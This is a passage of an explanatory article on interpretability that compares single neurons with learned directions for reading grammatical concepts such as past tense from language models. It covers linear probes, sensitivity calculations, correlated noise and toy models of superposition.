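# Single neurons and learned directions: how language models encode grammatical concepts such as past tense

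## Neurons, directions and how past tense is read from a model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In between, it computes long lists of numbers. Some of these numbers must vary with grammar, because models seldom continue "Yesterday she" with "walks". Interpretability researchers, who study what such networks compute internally, have looked for grammatical concepts like past tense in single entries of the lists, called neurons, and in patterns across many entries, called directions.

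The two searches can give very different results on the same model. The best single neuron may be a poor indicator of past tense, while a weighted sum of all the neurons separates past from present almost without error. Whether that gap is meaningful depends on which numbers count as neurons and what "past tense" means, and published studies define both differently.

### Activation vectors and two kinds of neuron

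For every token of the input, each layer of the model produces an activation vector, an ordered list of numbers. The models discussed here are nearly all transformers, whose layers contain an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector on its own. Both blocks add their output to a running sum called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as plain addition:

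stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Every later layer therefore receives the token's original representation plus everything that earlier layers have added. The length of the residual stream stays the same throughout a model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which examined word inflection in 25 models, gives this length as 768 in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and 4,096 in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

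The MLP block has a second list inside it. In its standard form the block multiplies the residual-stream vector *h* by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result separately, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the stream's length. Leaving out a rescaling step, that is

*a* = σ(W₁*h* + b₁), MLP output = W₂*a* + b₂

The entries of *a* are the MLP activations. There are usually many more of them than there are residual coordinates.

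"Neuron" can mean an entry of either list. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) uses the word only for the entries of *a*. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses it for a single dimension of any component. By that definition, one layer of BERT-base, an early Google model, has 768 neurons in its output and another 64 in the output of each attention head. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the coordinates of the residual stream.

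So two papers can both report on "single neurons" in one model and have no measurement in common. The function σ acts on each MLP activation separately, which makes those coordinates a privileged basis, whereas no such operation singles out the coordinates of the residual stream. Coordinate 300 of the residual stream is also the same running total at layer 3 and at layer 9, whereas MLP neuron 300 of layer 3 is unrelated to MLP neuron 300 of layer 9. The safe practice is to state each time whether the neurons lie in the MLP activations, the MLP outputs, the attention outputs or the residual stream, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does.

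### Directions

A direction is a list of weights *w*, one for each neuron, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Its reading on an activation vector *h* is the weighted sum

*w*·*h* = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

A toy model has three neurons, whose values are (0.9, −0.3, 1.2) at the word "walked" and (0.6, 0.3, −0.6) at "walks". The direction (2/3, 1/3, 2/3) gives a reading of 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.3 for "walked" and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.1 for "walks". A concept is distributed when its direction has non-zero weight on many neurons, as this direction does.

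Reading one neuron is a special case of the same operation. The direction (1, 0, 0) returns the value of the first neuron, which is 0.9 for "walked" and 0.6 for "walks", and ignores the others. Directions like this, with one weight of 1 and zeros elsewhere, together form the model's native basis. Since every neuron is among the candidate directions, the best direction can't do worse than the best neuron on the data used for fitting. Finding a direction that beats every neuron therefore means little unless the study also reports the size of the lead and shows that it holds on new data.

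The simplest way to find a direction is to average the activations over past-tense examples and over present-tense examples, then subtract one average from the other. Li and Subramani do this for pairs of inflections such as "-ed" and "-ing". In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied tense and aspect in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They multiply each class average by the (pseudo-)inverse of the class's covariance matrix before scaling it to length 1, which reduces the weight on combinations of neurons that vary a great deal within the class. A researcher can also train a classifier and use its weights as the direction.

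### Linear probes and their scores

Such a classifier is called a probe. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives the usual linear form, logits = W*h* + b, where each row of W holds the weights for one class and the probe predicts the class with the highest logit. With two classes, this reduces to one list of weights and a threshold, and the probe predicts "past" when *w*·*h* + b is above zero. The weights, scaled to length 1, are a direction. Gurnee and colleagues allow the probe at most *k* non-zero weights, so at *k* = 1 it uses a single neuron.

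A probe on Llama's residual stream has 4,096 weights per class, enough to fit chance patterns in its training examples. Researchers therefore train it on one part of the data and score it on a held-out part. This doesn't rule out memorisation if the same words appear in both parts, because the probe can memorise "walked" as a past form and then be tested on it. To check for this, Li and Subramani assign every word form a random class as a control label, train an identical probe on those labels, and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's.

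Choosing the best single neuron also calls for held-out data. Suppose 4,096 neurons contained only noise and a researcher correlated each one with the tense of 100 sentences. The best neuron would typically reach a correlation above 0.3 by chance, then drop to about zero on new sentences.

Three scores recur in this literature. Accuracy is the share of items labelled correctly, and it flatters a probe when one class is rare. Past forms make up 5,604 of the 54,816 English words in Li and Subramani's data, so a classifier that never answered "past" would be right on about 90% of them if the question were simply "past or not?". The F1 score guards against this. It combines precision (of the items labelled past, how many are past) with recall (of the items that are past, how many the probe found):

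F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If 100 of 1,000 words are in the past tense, a probe that correctly labels 80 of them as past and wrongly labels 20 other words as past has an accuracy of 96% and an F1 of 0.8. A classifier that never labels a word as past has an accuracy of 90% and an F1 of 0.

Scoring a neuron by its correlation with a label doesn't require a threshold. de Varda and colleagues code a binary label as 1 or 0, find the neuron whose values correlate with it most strongly on training data, and report that neuron's correlation *r* on held-out data. This scale differs from accuracy, and an *r* of 0.5 corresponds to about 72% correct if the two classes are equally common and the neuron's values within each class follow bell curves of equal width.

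A probe detects that information is available in an activation, but none of these scores establishes that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues note that such methods do not generally give causal evidence. To get that evidence, a researcher has to change the activation and observe the output.

### Four things called "past tense"

Studies of tense in language models measure at least four different things, and they read them at different tokens.

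| Sense | Example | Where a researcher reads it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence tense | "The girl who lives next door walked home" counts as past | Over the whole sentence, usually a sum or average of all tokens |
| Verb marking | In that sentence "walked" is past and "lives" is present | At the verb itself, or at its last token if it has several |
| Form pair | "walk" and "walked" | At each of the two words, then the difference between them |
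| Next-word tense | After "Yesterday she", the model favours "walked" over "walks" | At "she", before any verb has appeared |

*What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test that labels each sentence by the tense of its main clause's verb. The training and test sentences had different main verbs, so "walked" could not be the target in both. A classifier could still score well without finding the main clause. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the tense of the main verb was also the majority tense of the sentence, and a classifier that used only word statistics reached 77.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

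Klerings and colleagues added up the activations of all tokens in a sentence and divided the sum by the square root of its length. Their best probes separated past, present and future with an F1 of 1.0 in both models. They kept only sentences with one unambiguous combination of tense and aspect, which excluded cases like "the girl who lives next door".

Verb marking is more local. Li and Subramani apply linear probes to the residual stream at a word's last token. In GPT-2 small, these probes labelled 95.6% of past forms correctly, averaged over layers. Spelling may explain part of this accuracy. At the earliest point they probed in that model, where context has had little chance to affect the representation, accuracy over all inflections was already 93.9%. In "They put the keys away", only context could settle the tense, because the present and past forms of "put" are spelled the same. Li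 and Subramani do not examine such ambiguous forms separately.

A probe that appears to detect the tense of a sentence may largely be detecting verb endings. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) traced which tokens matter when a probe classifies sentences by tense using BERT's representations. Verb endings such as "-ed" and "-s", which are often separate tokens in BERT, had a consistently high influence across layers.

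The form pair concerns a relation between words. Li and Subramani illustrate it with "walk", "walked", "jump" and "jumped", which a model could place close together by meaning (walk, walked) or by grammar (walked, jumped). If all verbs shared one past-tense direction, the step from "walk" to "walked" would be parallel to the step from "jump" to "jumped". Some inflection data do not test this, such as the morphology set used by de Varda and colleagues, which has 998 pairs of invented words, one correctly inflected and one not. The label marks the correct word, so a neuron that tracks the label tracks whether a word is well formed, regardless of its tense.

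Researchers usually measure next-word tense in the model's output as the difference between the logits, or raw scores, of two candidate words, here "walked" and "walks". Arora and colleagues use this measure for subject–verb agreement, comparing "are" with "is" after "The parents", so their evidence concerns grammatical number. In GPT-style models, the activation at "she" depends only on "Yesterday she", which contains no past form to detect. A neuron that fires on the ending "-ed" could therefore be inactive at "she", and a neuron that raises the probability of "walked" could be inactive at "walked", where the model is predicting the word after it. Researchers need to test whether a finding about one sense of past tense holds for another.

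### Two traditions and an ambiguous result

Both approaches are older than language models. In 1986, the connectionist researchers Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described how a network can represent a concept across many units, and Paul Smolensky, another connectionist, argued that a network's high-level concepts need not correspond to individual neurons. The best-known example of this view came later, from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning recovered the syntactic trees of sentences from a linear projection of BERT's activations.

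Researchers also searched for single neurons with specialised roles. In 2015 Andrej Karpathy and colleagues inspected recurrent networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks and line length, and later work linked single neurons to sentiment and syntax. *Mechanistic?* (2024), which reviews this history, reports that critics objected that a large model cannot be reduced to the sum of its parts, and that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions. This idea has led many researchers to study the learned dictionaries of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. Neuroscientists have had the same dispute for decades. De Varda and colleagues recount that some cells in the visual cortex respond to edges of one orientation, while many neurons in the frontal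 lobes of macaques respond to several aspects of a task at once.

The dispute matters most when a researcher scores every neuron in a layer and finds that even the best one is a weak indicator of past tense, which is a common result. The layer may have no information about tense at that token. The information may also be in the MLP activations when the researcher looked at the residual stream, or the labels may describe sentence tense when the neurons respond to verb marking. Or tense may be easy to read along a direction that matches no single neuron.

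The best neuron's score is not enough to distinguish these cases. It helps to compare it with a probe that has access to all the neurons, trained on the same activations and labels and scored on the same held-out items. If that probe also fails, tense is probably absent from those activations, or at least cannot be read with a weighted sum. If it succeeds, the information is present, and the individual neurons are weak because of how it is oriented relative to the model's axes. One can then calculate how weak each neuron should be.

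## Why a concept spread over many neurons scores poorly on each one

### Two concepts on two neurons

The smallest case has two neurons and two concepts, tense and grammatical number. Past counts as +1 and present as −1, plural as +1 and singular as −1. Suppose a layer codes tense along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and number along (1, −1)/√2, so that its activation vector is

*h* = tense × (1, 1)/√2 + number × (1, −1)/√2

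| Sentence | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading along the tense direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past, plural | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |
| Past, singular | 0 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Present, plural | 0 | −1.41 | −1 |
| Present, singular | −1.41 | 0 | −1 |

A researcher who reads only neuron 1 can identify the tense when its value is 1.41 or −1.41. At 0, the sentence could be past singular or present plural, so the researcher has to guess. If the four combinations of tense and number are equally common, the researcher is right 75% of the time. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because a threshold just below 0 classifies every past singular sentence correctly and every present plural sentence incorrectly. Neuron 2 also gives 75% accuracy on tense, and each neuron gives 75% on number. Reading the tense direction instead separates past from present every time.

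The two concepts in this layer lie at right angles in two dimensions, so they are not in superposition, but their directions don't line up with the neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes superposition from basis alignment using a matrix W with one column for each feature's direction. A layer has superposition if WᵀW has no inverse, which is always true when there are more features than dimensions. It is basis-aligned if each column of W has a single non-zero entry. In the example, WᵀW is the identity matrix and neither column lies on an axis, so the layer has neither property. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) calls such a rotated code distributed only in a trivial sense, because rotation doesn't change the geometry. But the rotation halves the advantage over guessing for anyone reading single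 neurons.

Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each concept its own neuron again. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that a suitable rotation exists when the features are orthogonal and there are no more features than neurons. When there are more features than neurons, no such rotation exists because some features have to share neurons, as Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*.

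A network can easily end up with a rotated code. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix, and the weights that read the embeddings by its inverse, leaves the outputs the same but changes the meaning of every coordinate. If nothing in the architecture or training favours particular coordinates, there is no reason to expect tense to lie along one of them. Elhage and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the transformer's residual stream, but not to the MLP activations, which have a privileged basis.

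Even MLP neurons can have a use for mixed axes. The Alignment Forum post gives the example of a layer that has to compute the product of two independent quantities *x* and *y*. A convenient method uses the identity

*xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4

and approximates each square with a few neurons. Those neurons respond to *x* + *y* or to *x* − *y*, and they look mixed to anyone who expected one for *x* and another for *y*. With tense and number in the place of *x* and *y*, these are the two neurons of the table. The post has no demonstration of this in a trained language model, and its author expects superposition to explain a substantial part of the mixing that researchers observe.

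The 75% score also depends on the test sentences. If every sentence has a plural subject, neuron 1 has a value of 1.41 for past and 0 for present, so it identifies the tense perfectly. Its score falls only when the sentences mix singular and plural subjects. A single-neuron score therefore depends on both how strongly the neuron responds to tense and how much the other concepts on that neuron vary in the data.

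### The sensitivity of a neuron and of a direction

A real layer has hundreds or thousands of neurons and carries far more than two concepts. The calculation stays manageable if everything other than tense counts as noise. Let the average activation over past-tense sentences and the average over present-tense sentences lie a distance *a* apart, along a unit vector *v*. On neuron *i* the two averages then differ by *a*vᵢ. If the neuron's values have a standard deviation of σᵢ within each tense, its sensitivity is

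d′ᵢ = *a*|vᵢ| / σᵢ

"Noise" here means the variation in a neuron's activation among sentences of the same tense. It comes from differences in the sentences' subjects, verbs, topics and lengths, because a language model computes the same activations every time it processes the same text. Neuroscientists, who developed most of this theory, usually use "noise" to mean the variation in a brain cell's responses to repetitions of one stimulus. The algebra is the same, but a researcher who studies language models can make σᵢ smaller by choosing more uniform sentences.

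Sensitivity converts to accuracy if the values within each tense follow bell curves of equal width. With the two tenses equally common, the best threshold lies halfway between the averages, d′/2 standard deviations from each. The share of correct answers is

accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. In the two-neuron example *a* is 2, and v₁ and σ₁ are both 0.71, so neuron 1 has a sensitivity of 2. The formula then predicts 84% instead of the true 75%, because a neuron with three possible values is far from a bell curve. The formula suits neurons that many small influences affect, and it is only a rough guide for MLP neurons that are inactive on most tokens.

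A direction *w* has a reading whose averages differ by *a*(*w*·*v*). The variance of that reading is *w*ᵀΣ*w*, where Σ is the noise covariance matrix. It holds each neuron's variance on its diagonal and, off the diagonal, how much each pair of neurons varies together. Hence

d′(*w*) = *a*|*w*·*v*| / √(*w*ᵀΣ*w*)

To find the best direction, write *u* = Σ^½*w*. The expression becomes *a*|*u*·Σ^(−½)*v*| / |*u*|. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, and it reaches that limit only when the vectors are parallel. The best *w* is therefore proportional to Σ⁻¹*v*, and its sensitivity satisfies

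d′² = *a*² *v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*

*Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations* (Kanitscheider, Coen-Cagli and colleagues, 2015) uses the same expression for two nearly identical visual stimuli, replacing *av* with the change in the neurons' average responses. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* (Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues, 2021) extends it to stimuli that are far apart, where it equals d′² up to a constant factor. If the two classes have different covariance matrices, the sum of the two replaces Σ, as in *Interpretation of correlated neural variability from models of feed-forward and recurrent circuits*. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) also uses the formula in language models. It applies Σ⁻¹ to the difference between the average activations for true and false statements in Meta's Llama 2 models, and identifies the result with linear discriminant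 analysis, a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936.

The simplest case has independent noise with the same standard deviation σ on every neuron. The best direction is then *v* itself, with d′ = *a*/σ. Since *v* has length 1, its squared coordinates add up to 1, and so

d′₁² + d′₂² + … + d′ₙ² = *a*²/σ² = d′²

The squared sensitivities of the neurons add up to the squared sensitivity of the direction, d′². If *n* neurons contribute equally, each has a sensitivity of d′/√*n*, which is very small when *n* is in the thousands. Accuracies do not add this way. Kafashan and colleagues recorded between 273 and 386 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice and tested how well a weighted sum of the neurons' activity could distinguish two directions of movement. After they shuffled the data to remove correlations between neurons, the information grew linearly with the number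 of neurons, while the percentage of correct answers levelled off.

### What to expect from 768 or 4,096 neurons

Suppose the best direction for tense, *v*, has a sensitivity of 4, which makes it 97.7% accurate. Suppose also that *v* points in a random direction relative to the neurons, as it might in a residual stream without a privileged basis. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 neurons, so a typical coordinate of *v* is 1/√768, or about 0.036. A neuron with that weight has a sensitivity of 0.14 and is 53% accurate.

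The best of the 768 neurons does only a little better. The largest coordinate of a random unit vector with 768 coordinates is usually about 0.12, which gives a sensitivity of 0.48 and an accuracy of about 60%. In Llama 3.1 8B's stream of 4,096 neurons, the largest coordinate is about 0.06 and the best neuron reaches 55%. So even when a layer codes tense almost perfectly, its best single neuron can be wrong on 45% of sentences.

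Combining neurons raises the score slowly. For a sum of neurons with the right weights, the squared sensitivity is 16 times the share of *v*'s squared length that lies on those neurons. Accuracy of 90% requires a sensitivity of 2.56, so the chosen neurons must account for 41% of the squared length. The 9% of neurons with the largest weights, roughly 70 of 768, account for that much, while a random selection would need about 315 neurons.

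| Neurons used, largest weights first | Expected accuracy, 768 neurons | Expected accuracy, 4,096 neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 55% |
| 10 | 74% | 63% |
| 70 | 90% | 76% |
| 370 | 97% | 90% |
| All | 97.7% | 97.7% |

These figures are predictions for one idealised case and serve as a baseline, while the measured scores for small sets of neurons come from probing studies. If the best neuron in a 768-neuron stream scores 75% and the best direction scores 97.7%, their sensitivities are 1.35 and 4. Under equal and independent noise, that neuron's weight in *v* is 1.35/4, or 0.34, almost three times what chance would give. The layer would then have a moderate tendency to encode tense in that neuron, even though the neuron scores well below the best direction.

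Scores near the baseline are also hard to measure. On the correlation scale that de Varda and colleagues use, the best neuron would have an *r* of about 0.23 with tense in the smaller stream and 0.12 in the larger one. With only 100 sentences, the highest correlation among 4,096 neurons would exceed 0.3 by chance alone, so a search will probably return a neuron that scored well by chance instead of the best one. With about 1,000 sentences, the highest chance correlation falls to 0.12, but ranking the neurons reliably takes more sentences than that.

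### Where the argument weakens

The adding-up rule fails when the neurons' noise is correlated. If two neurons have equal weights in *v*, equal noise and a noise correlation of ρ, the squared sensitivity of the best direction is the sum of their squared sensitivities divided by 1 + ρ. A correlation of 0.5 reduces it to two thirds of that sum, and a correlation of −0.5 doubles it. In the two-neuron example, a change in grammatical number raises one neuron by exactly as much as it lowers the other, so ρ is −1. Adding the two values cancels the noise completely, so the direction is perfect even though each neuron alone is mediocre.

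*The Sign Rule and Beyond*, a theoretical study of neural codes, recounts experiments on brains showing that noise correlations can improve a population's coding, worsen it or barely change it. In Kafashan and colleagues' mice, the correlations reduced the information about movement in every dataset. The effect also depends on how the neurons' activity is read out. In *Population Decoding in Rat Barrel Cortex*, a study of the area that receives signals from a rat's whiskers, removing the correlations improved simple pooling of the neurons by 44% on average but made no systematic difference to the best weighted sum.

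One form of correlation puts a ceiling on every direction. If the noise moves the activation along *v* itself, it looks exactly like a change of tense, and *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains that adding more neurons cannot average such noise away. Kafashan and colleagues fit the information in *N* neurons with

I = 1 / (1/(*cN*) + 1/I∞)

where *c* is the contribution of each neuron without the ceiling and I∞ is the ceiling. In a language model, sentences that mark their tense more or less clearly could have this effect. Suppose the neurons' squared sensitivities add up to 16 and the ceiling is also 16. The direction then has a squared sensitivity of 8 and an accuracy of 92%, while the best of 768 neurons stays at about 60%. Its own noise hardly changes, because only a small part of the shared variation falls on any one neuron.

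*Convergent Evolution* (2026), a study of how language models represent numbers, shows that two sets of embeddings with the same signal strength can differ in separability along the best direction by a factor of up to (T − 1) times the condition number of the within-class covariance. T is the number of classes, and the condition number is the ratio of the largest variance along any direction to the smallest. With two classes, such as past and present, the maximum factor is the condition number. A strong tense signal, with class averages far apart, therefore does not guarantee a good probe score, because the score also depends on the noise within each class.

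Correlated noise also makes a probe's weights hard to interpret. Suppose a layer stores tense on neuron 1 alone, along (1, 0), and number along (0.6, 0.8). Neuron 1's activation is 1.6 or 0.4 for past and −0.4 or −1.6 for present, so it identifies the tense perfectly. But a probe trained to maximize the gap between the classes will use the direction (0.8, −0.6), which cancels number. This direction puts substantial weight on neuron 2, which does not respond to tense. Many non-zero weights in a probe therefore don't establish that a concept is distributed. Kafashan and colleagues similarly kept cells with no appreciable tuning to the stimulus in their analysis, on average 34% of the total, because such cells can still contribute through their correlations with others.

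*The Geometry of Truth* describes this tilt as a weakness of logistic regression, a standard way to train probes, and tests its effect on the model's behaviour. In Llama 2 13B, the study trained probes on statements about cities, then added their directions to the activations for false statements about Spanish words. The effect was scored on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model is as confident in false statements as in true ones. The logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the plain difference of averages scored 0.77, although the two kinds of probe classified those statements with similar accuracy. This evidence concerns truth, not tense, but the reason for the tilt applies to any concept whose direction overlaps with others, so the direction that best detects past tense may not be the one along which the model stores it.

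A neuron's sensitivity depends on its weight vᵢ divided by its noise σᵢ. A neuron with a small weight can therefore outperform one with a large weight if it has much less noise. In the 768-neuron example, reducing the noise of a neuron with the typical weight of 0.036 to a tenth of the others' raises its accuracy from 53% to 76%, although *v* has not changed. De Varda and colleagues rescaled every neuron to the same variance before comparing readout weights across neurons.

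Looking for a concept only where activations vary most is the opposite mistake. Kafashan and colleagues found that about 38% of the combinations of neurons, the most variable ones, held 90% of the noise variance. A readout limited to those combinations recovered only 59% of the information about movement. The less variable combinations carried less signal but also much less noise.

**Directions concentrated on a few neurons.** The baseline of 60% assumes that *v* is random. If training places half of *v*'s squared length on one neuron, that neuron has a weight of 0.71 and a sensitivity of 2.8, and it identifies 92% of sentences correctly. The other half can be spread thinly over the remaining 767 neurons, so the concept still meets the definition of distributed. de Varda and colleagues found some concentration of this kind in the residual streams of 12 models. In each model, the weights of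 a readout of linguistic features were concentrated on fewer neurons in the native basis than after a random rotation. None of these features is tense itself, but for them, at least, assuming a fully random *v* underestimates how well single neurons do.

All of the formulas rely on a difference between the two tenses' average activations. Suppose a pair of neurons has the values (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for past and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for present. Both averages are (0, 0), so every direction has a sensitivity of zero, and no weighted sum with a threshold gets more than 75% right. Multiplying the two values, which is a nonlinear operation, gives 1 for past and −1 for present. Kanitscheider and colleagues mention that cells in the primary visual cortex similarly carry information about faces that only sophisticated nonlinear processing can extract.

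There is some evidence that trained networks use nonlinear codes. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis on changing a model's behaviour by adding vectors to its activations, collects examples, including experiments in which distance along an axis distinguishes different classes instead of degrees of one property, and features that lie on curved surfaces. The thesis concludes that the strong claim that every feature has a linear direction is almost certainly false, but that directions remain good approximations for some features that people can interpret. Li and Subramani test for nonlinear encoding of inflection by training a linear probe and a small neural network at every layer. If the small network does much better than the linear probe, part of the information is in a nonlinear form.

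### What a low score can and cannot establish

If the best neuron in a 4,096-dimensional layer scores 55%, the layer might encode tense almost perfectly along a random direction, or it might not encode tense at all. The table shows what each combination of neuron and direction scores can mean, where neuron scores count as low or high relative to the baseline for the layer's size.

| | Best direction scores low | Best direction scores high |
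| --- | --- | --- |
| Best neuron scores low | Tense is absent at this layer and token, or nonlinear, or the data are too few to fit a direction | Tense is present along a direction that is far from every axis, or in many neurons that each respond to particular words |
| Best neuron scores high | The fit of the direction has failed, or the neuron's score is inflated | Tense lies close to an axis, perhaps with more information on other neurons |

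When both scores are low, it is useful to repeat the comparison at other layers and tokens and to add a nonlinear probe. If the scores stay low in all these tests, the more likely explanation is that the model doesn't encode the concept.

A single neuron should not score high when the learned direction scores low, because each neuron is itself one of the candidate directions. When this happens, the usual cause is too little data. A single-neuron classifier has to fit only a sign and a threshold, while a probe has to fit a weight for every neuron. In simulations with 50 neurons, Kanitscheider and colleagues needed about 25 trials per neuron in each condition before a trained decoder recovered 90% of the true information. At that ratio, 768 neurons would require 19,200 sentences in each tense. Most studies can manage with fewer, since losing 10% of a squared sensitivity of 16 lowers accuracy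 only from 97.7% to 97.1%. The loss becomes serious when there are only about as many sentences as neurons. The other possible cause is that the researcher chose the neuron and scored it on the same sentences.

A very local code can also produce the pattern that rotation predicts, a low neuron score with a high direction score. Olah gives the example of a layer with a separate neuron for each combination of colour and shape. A linear probe can detect red by adding up the neurons for red circles, red squares and so on, although the layer has no feature for red. Verbs could be encoded in the same way. Suppose a layer has one neuron for each of 50 past and 50 present forms, all equally common. Guessing "past" when the neuron for "walked" fires and "present" otherwise gives the right tense for 51% of the words, while the sum of the 50 past neurons gives it for all of them. Testing the probe on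 verbs absent from its training data distinguishes this code from a shared tense direction. With one neuron per form, the probe has learned no weights for the new verbs' neurons and has to guess, whereas a shared direction would still work.

If the direction passes that test, it encodes tense across verbs and does not line up with individual neurons. Researchers still can't tell from the two scores whether the layer has merely rotated a modest number of orthogonal features or has stored more features than it has neurons. In either case, *v* has small weights on many neurons, and the best neuron scores poorly. To tell which is true, a researcher has to find out how many other features the same neurons carry and how much the features' directions overlap.

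## Superposition: when a network stores features on shared neurons

When a layer stores more features than it has neurons, some of the features' directions must overlap. According to the superposition hypothesis, training produces these overlaps because they cause little error when most features are absent most of the time. This explanation fits rare features better than past tense, which is common in English.

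### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in networks small enough to draw on paper. The input *x* is a list of *n* artificial features. Each feature is 0 with a fixed probability, its sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then reconstructs it:

*h* = W*x*

*x*′ = ReLU(Wᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(WᵀW*x* + *b*)

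ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone. Column *i* of W, written Wᵢ, is the vector along which the network stores feature *i*. To read the feature back, the network takes the dot product of *h* with the same column and adds a constant, bᵢ. Training adjusts W and *b* to reduce the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. In a language model, importance would correspond to how much a feature improves the predictions.

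These data imitate what the researchers believe about real text, which is that it has more useful features than a model has neurons, that some features help more than others, and that most are rare (few tokens refer to Martin Luther King, for example). Because the data are artificial, the researchers know every feature and can look up its vector in W, whereas nobody has a complete list of features and their vectors for a language model.

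### Interference between directions

When feature *j* is active at strength 1, it adds Wᵢ·Wⱼ to the reading of feature *i*. This dot product is the interference between the two features. If both directions have length 1, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 when they are perpendicular.

When three directions in a plane are spaced as far apart as possible, each pair is 120° apart, and the cosine of 120° is −½. If a network stores features A, B and C along these directions and *b* is zero, the readings are as follows.

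| Active at strength 1 | Readings of A, B and C | After ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered perfectly, two are each recovered at half strength, and three cancel out. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the same geometry with red, green and blue as the three directions. A dark red and a medium salmon have identical vectors, because salmon contains all three primaries, which mostly cancel. If colours may contain at most two primaries, salmon is excluded and each vector stands for only one colour.

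The ReLU makes this scheme worthwhile. Without it, the two readings of −½ would count as errors, and Elhage and colleagues explain that a purely linear network never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions. It keeps the *m* most important ones and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the loss for inputs that contain a single feature at full strength is

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

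The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second is the error caused by interference. If *b* is zero or negative, any pair of features at 90° or more adds nothing to the second sum. Inputs with several active features produce more error, but they become uncommon as sparsity rises.

### Five features in two dimensions

When all five features are active on every input, the trained network stores the two most important ones at right angles and does not store the other three. At 80% sparsity it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% sparsity it stores all five, and their directions form a pentagon.

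In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, with an interference of 0.31, and non-neighbouring directions are 144° apart, with an interference of −0.81. When only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the two negative readings but leaves a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour. A negative bias can remove those too, but it also lowers the correct reading. Slightly longer vectors in the trained networks compensate for this.

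The pentagon fails when several features are active at once. If two features that are not neighbours are both at strength 1, each gets a reading of 0.19, while the absent feature between them gets 0.62. If all five are at full strength, their vectors add up to zero. At 90% sparsity, two or more features are active on only 8% of inputs, so these errors are tolerable. If every feature is always active, the errors occur on every input, and the network achieves a lower loss by storing two features accurately and outputting the average value for the other three.

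### The phase change

In the smallest case, with two features and one dimension, the network can either give the dimension to one feature and drop the other, or store both with opposite signs, so that *h* = x₁ − x₂. The switch between these arrangements is abrupt.

The losses can be worked out by hand. Let both features be active with probability *p*, and let the second be *r* times as important as the first, with *r* at most 1. The shared code is exact unless both are active, which happens with probability *p*². The larger value then comes out too small by the amount of the smaller one, and the smaller value comes out as 0. Both errors equal the smaller value, whose square averages 1/6. Dropping the second feature and always outputting its average costs *r* times its variance. The two losses are

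shared dimension: (1 + *r*)*p*²/6

second feature dropped: *r*(*p*/3 − *p*²/4)

Sharing is better when *p* is below 4*r*/(2 + 5*r*). The threshold is 57% for equally important features, but falls to 16% if the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, and to 2% if a hundredth as important. The best weights change abruptly at the threshold because the two codes have different weights.

Elhage and colleagues made a similar comparison and also trained ten networks at each combination of importance and sparsity. They found the same kind of sharp boundaries between networks that dropped the extra feature, networks that stored it on a shared dimension, and networks that gave it the dimension to itself. In larger networks, with 20 features and five dimensions, the less important features entered superposition first as sparsity increased, followed by the most important ones.

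There are many degrees of sharing. The study measures how much of a dimension feature *i* has with

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

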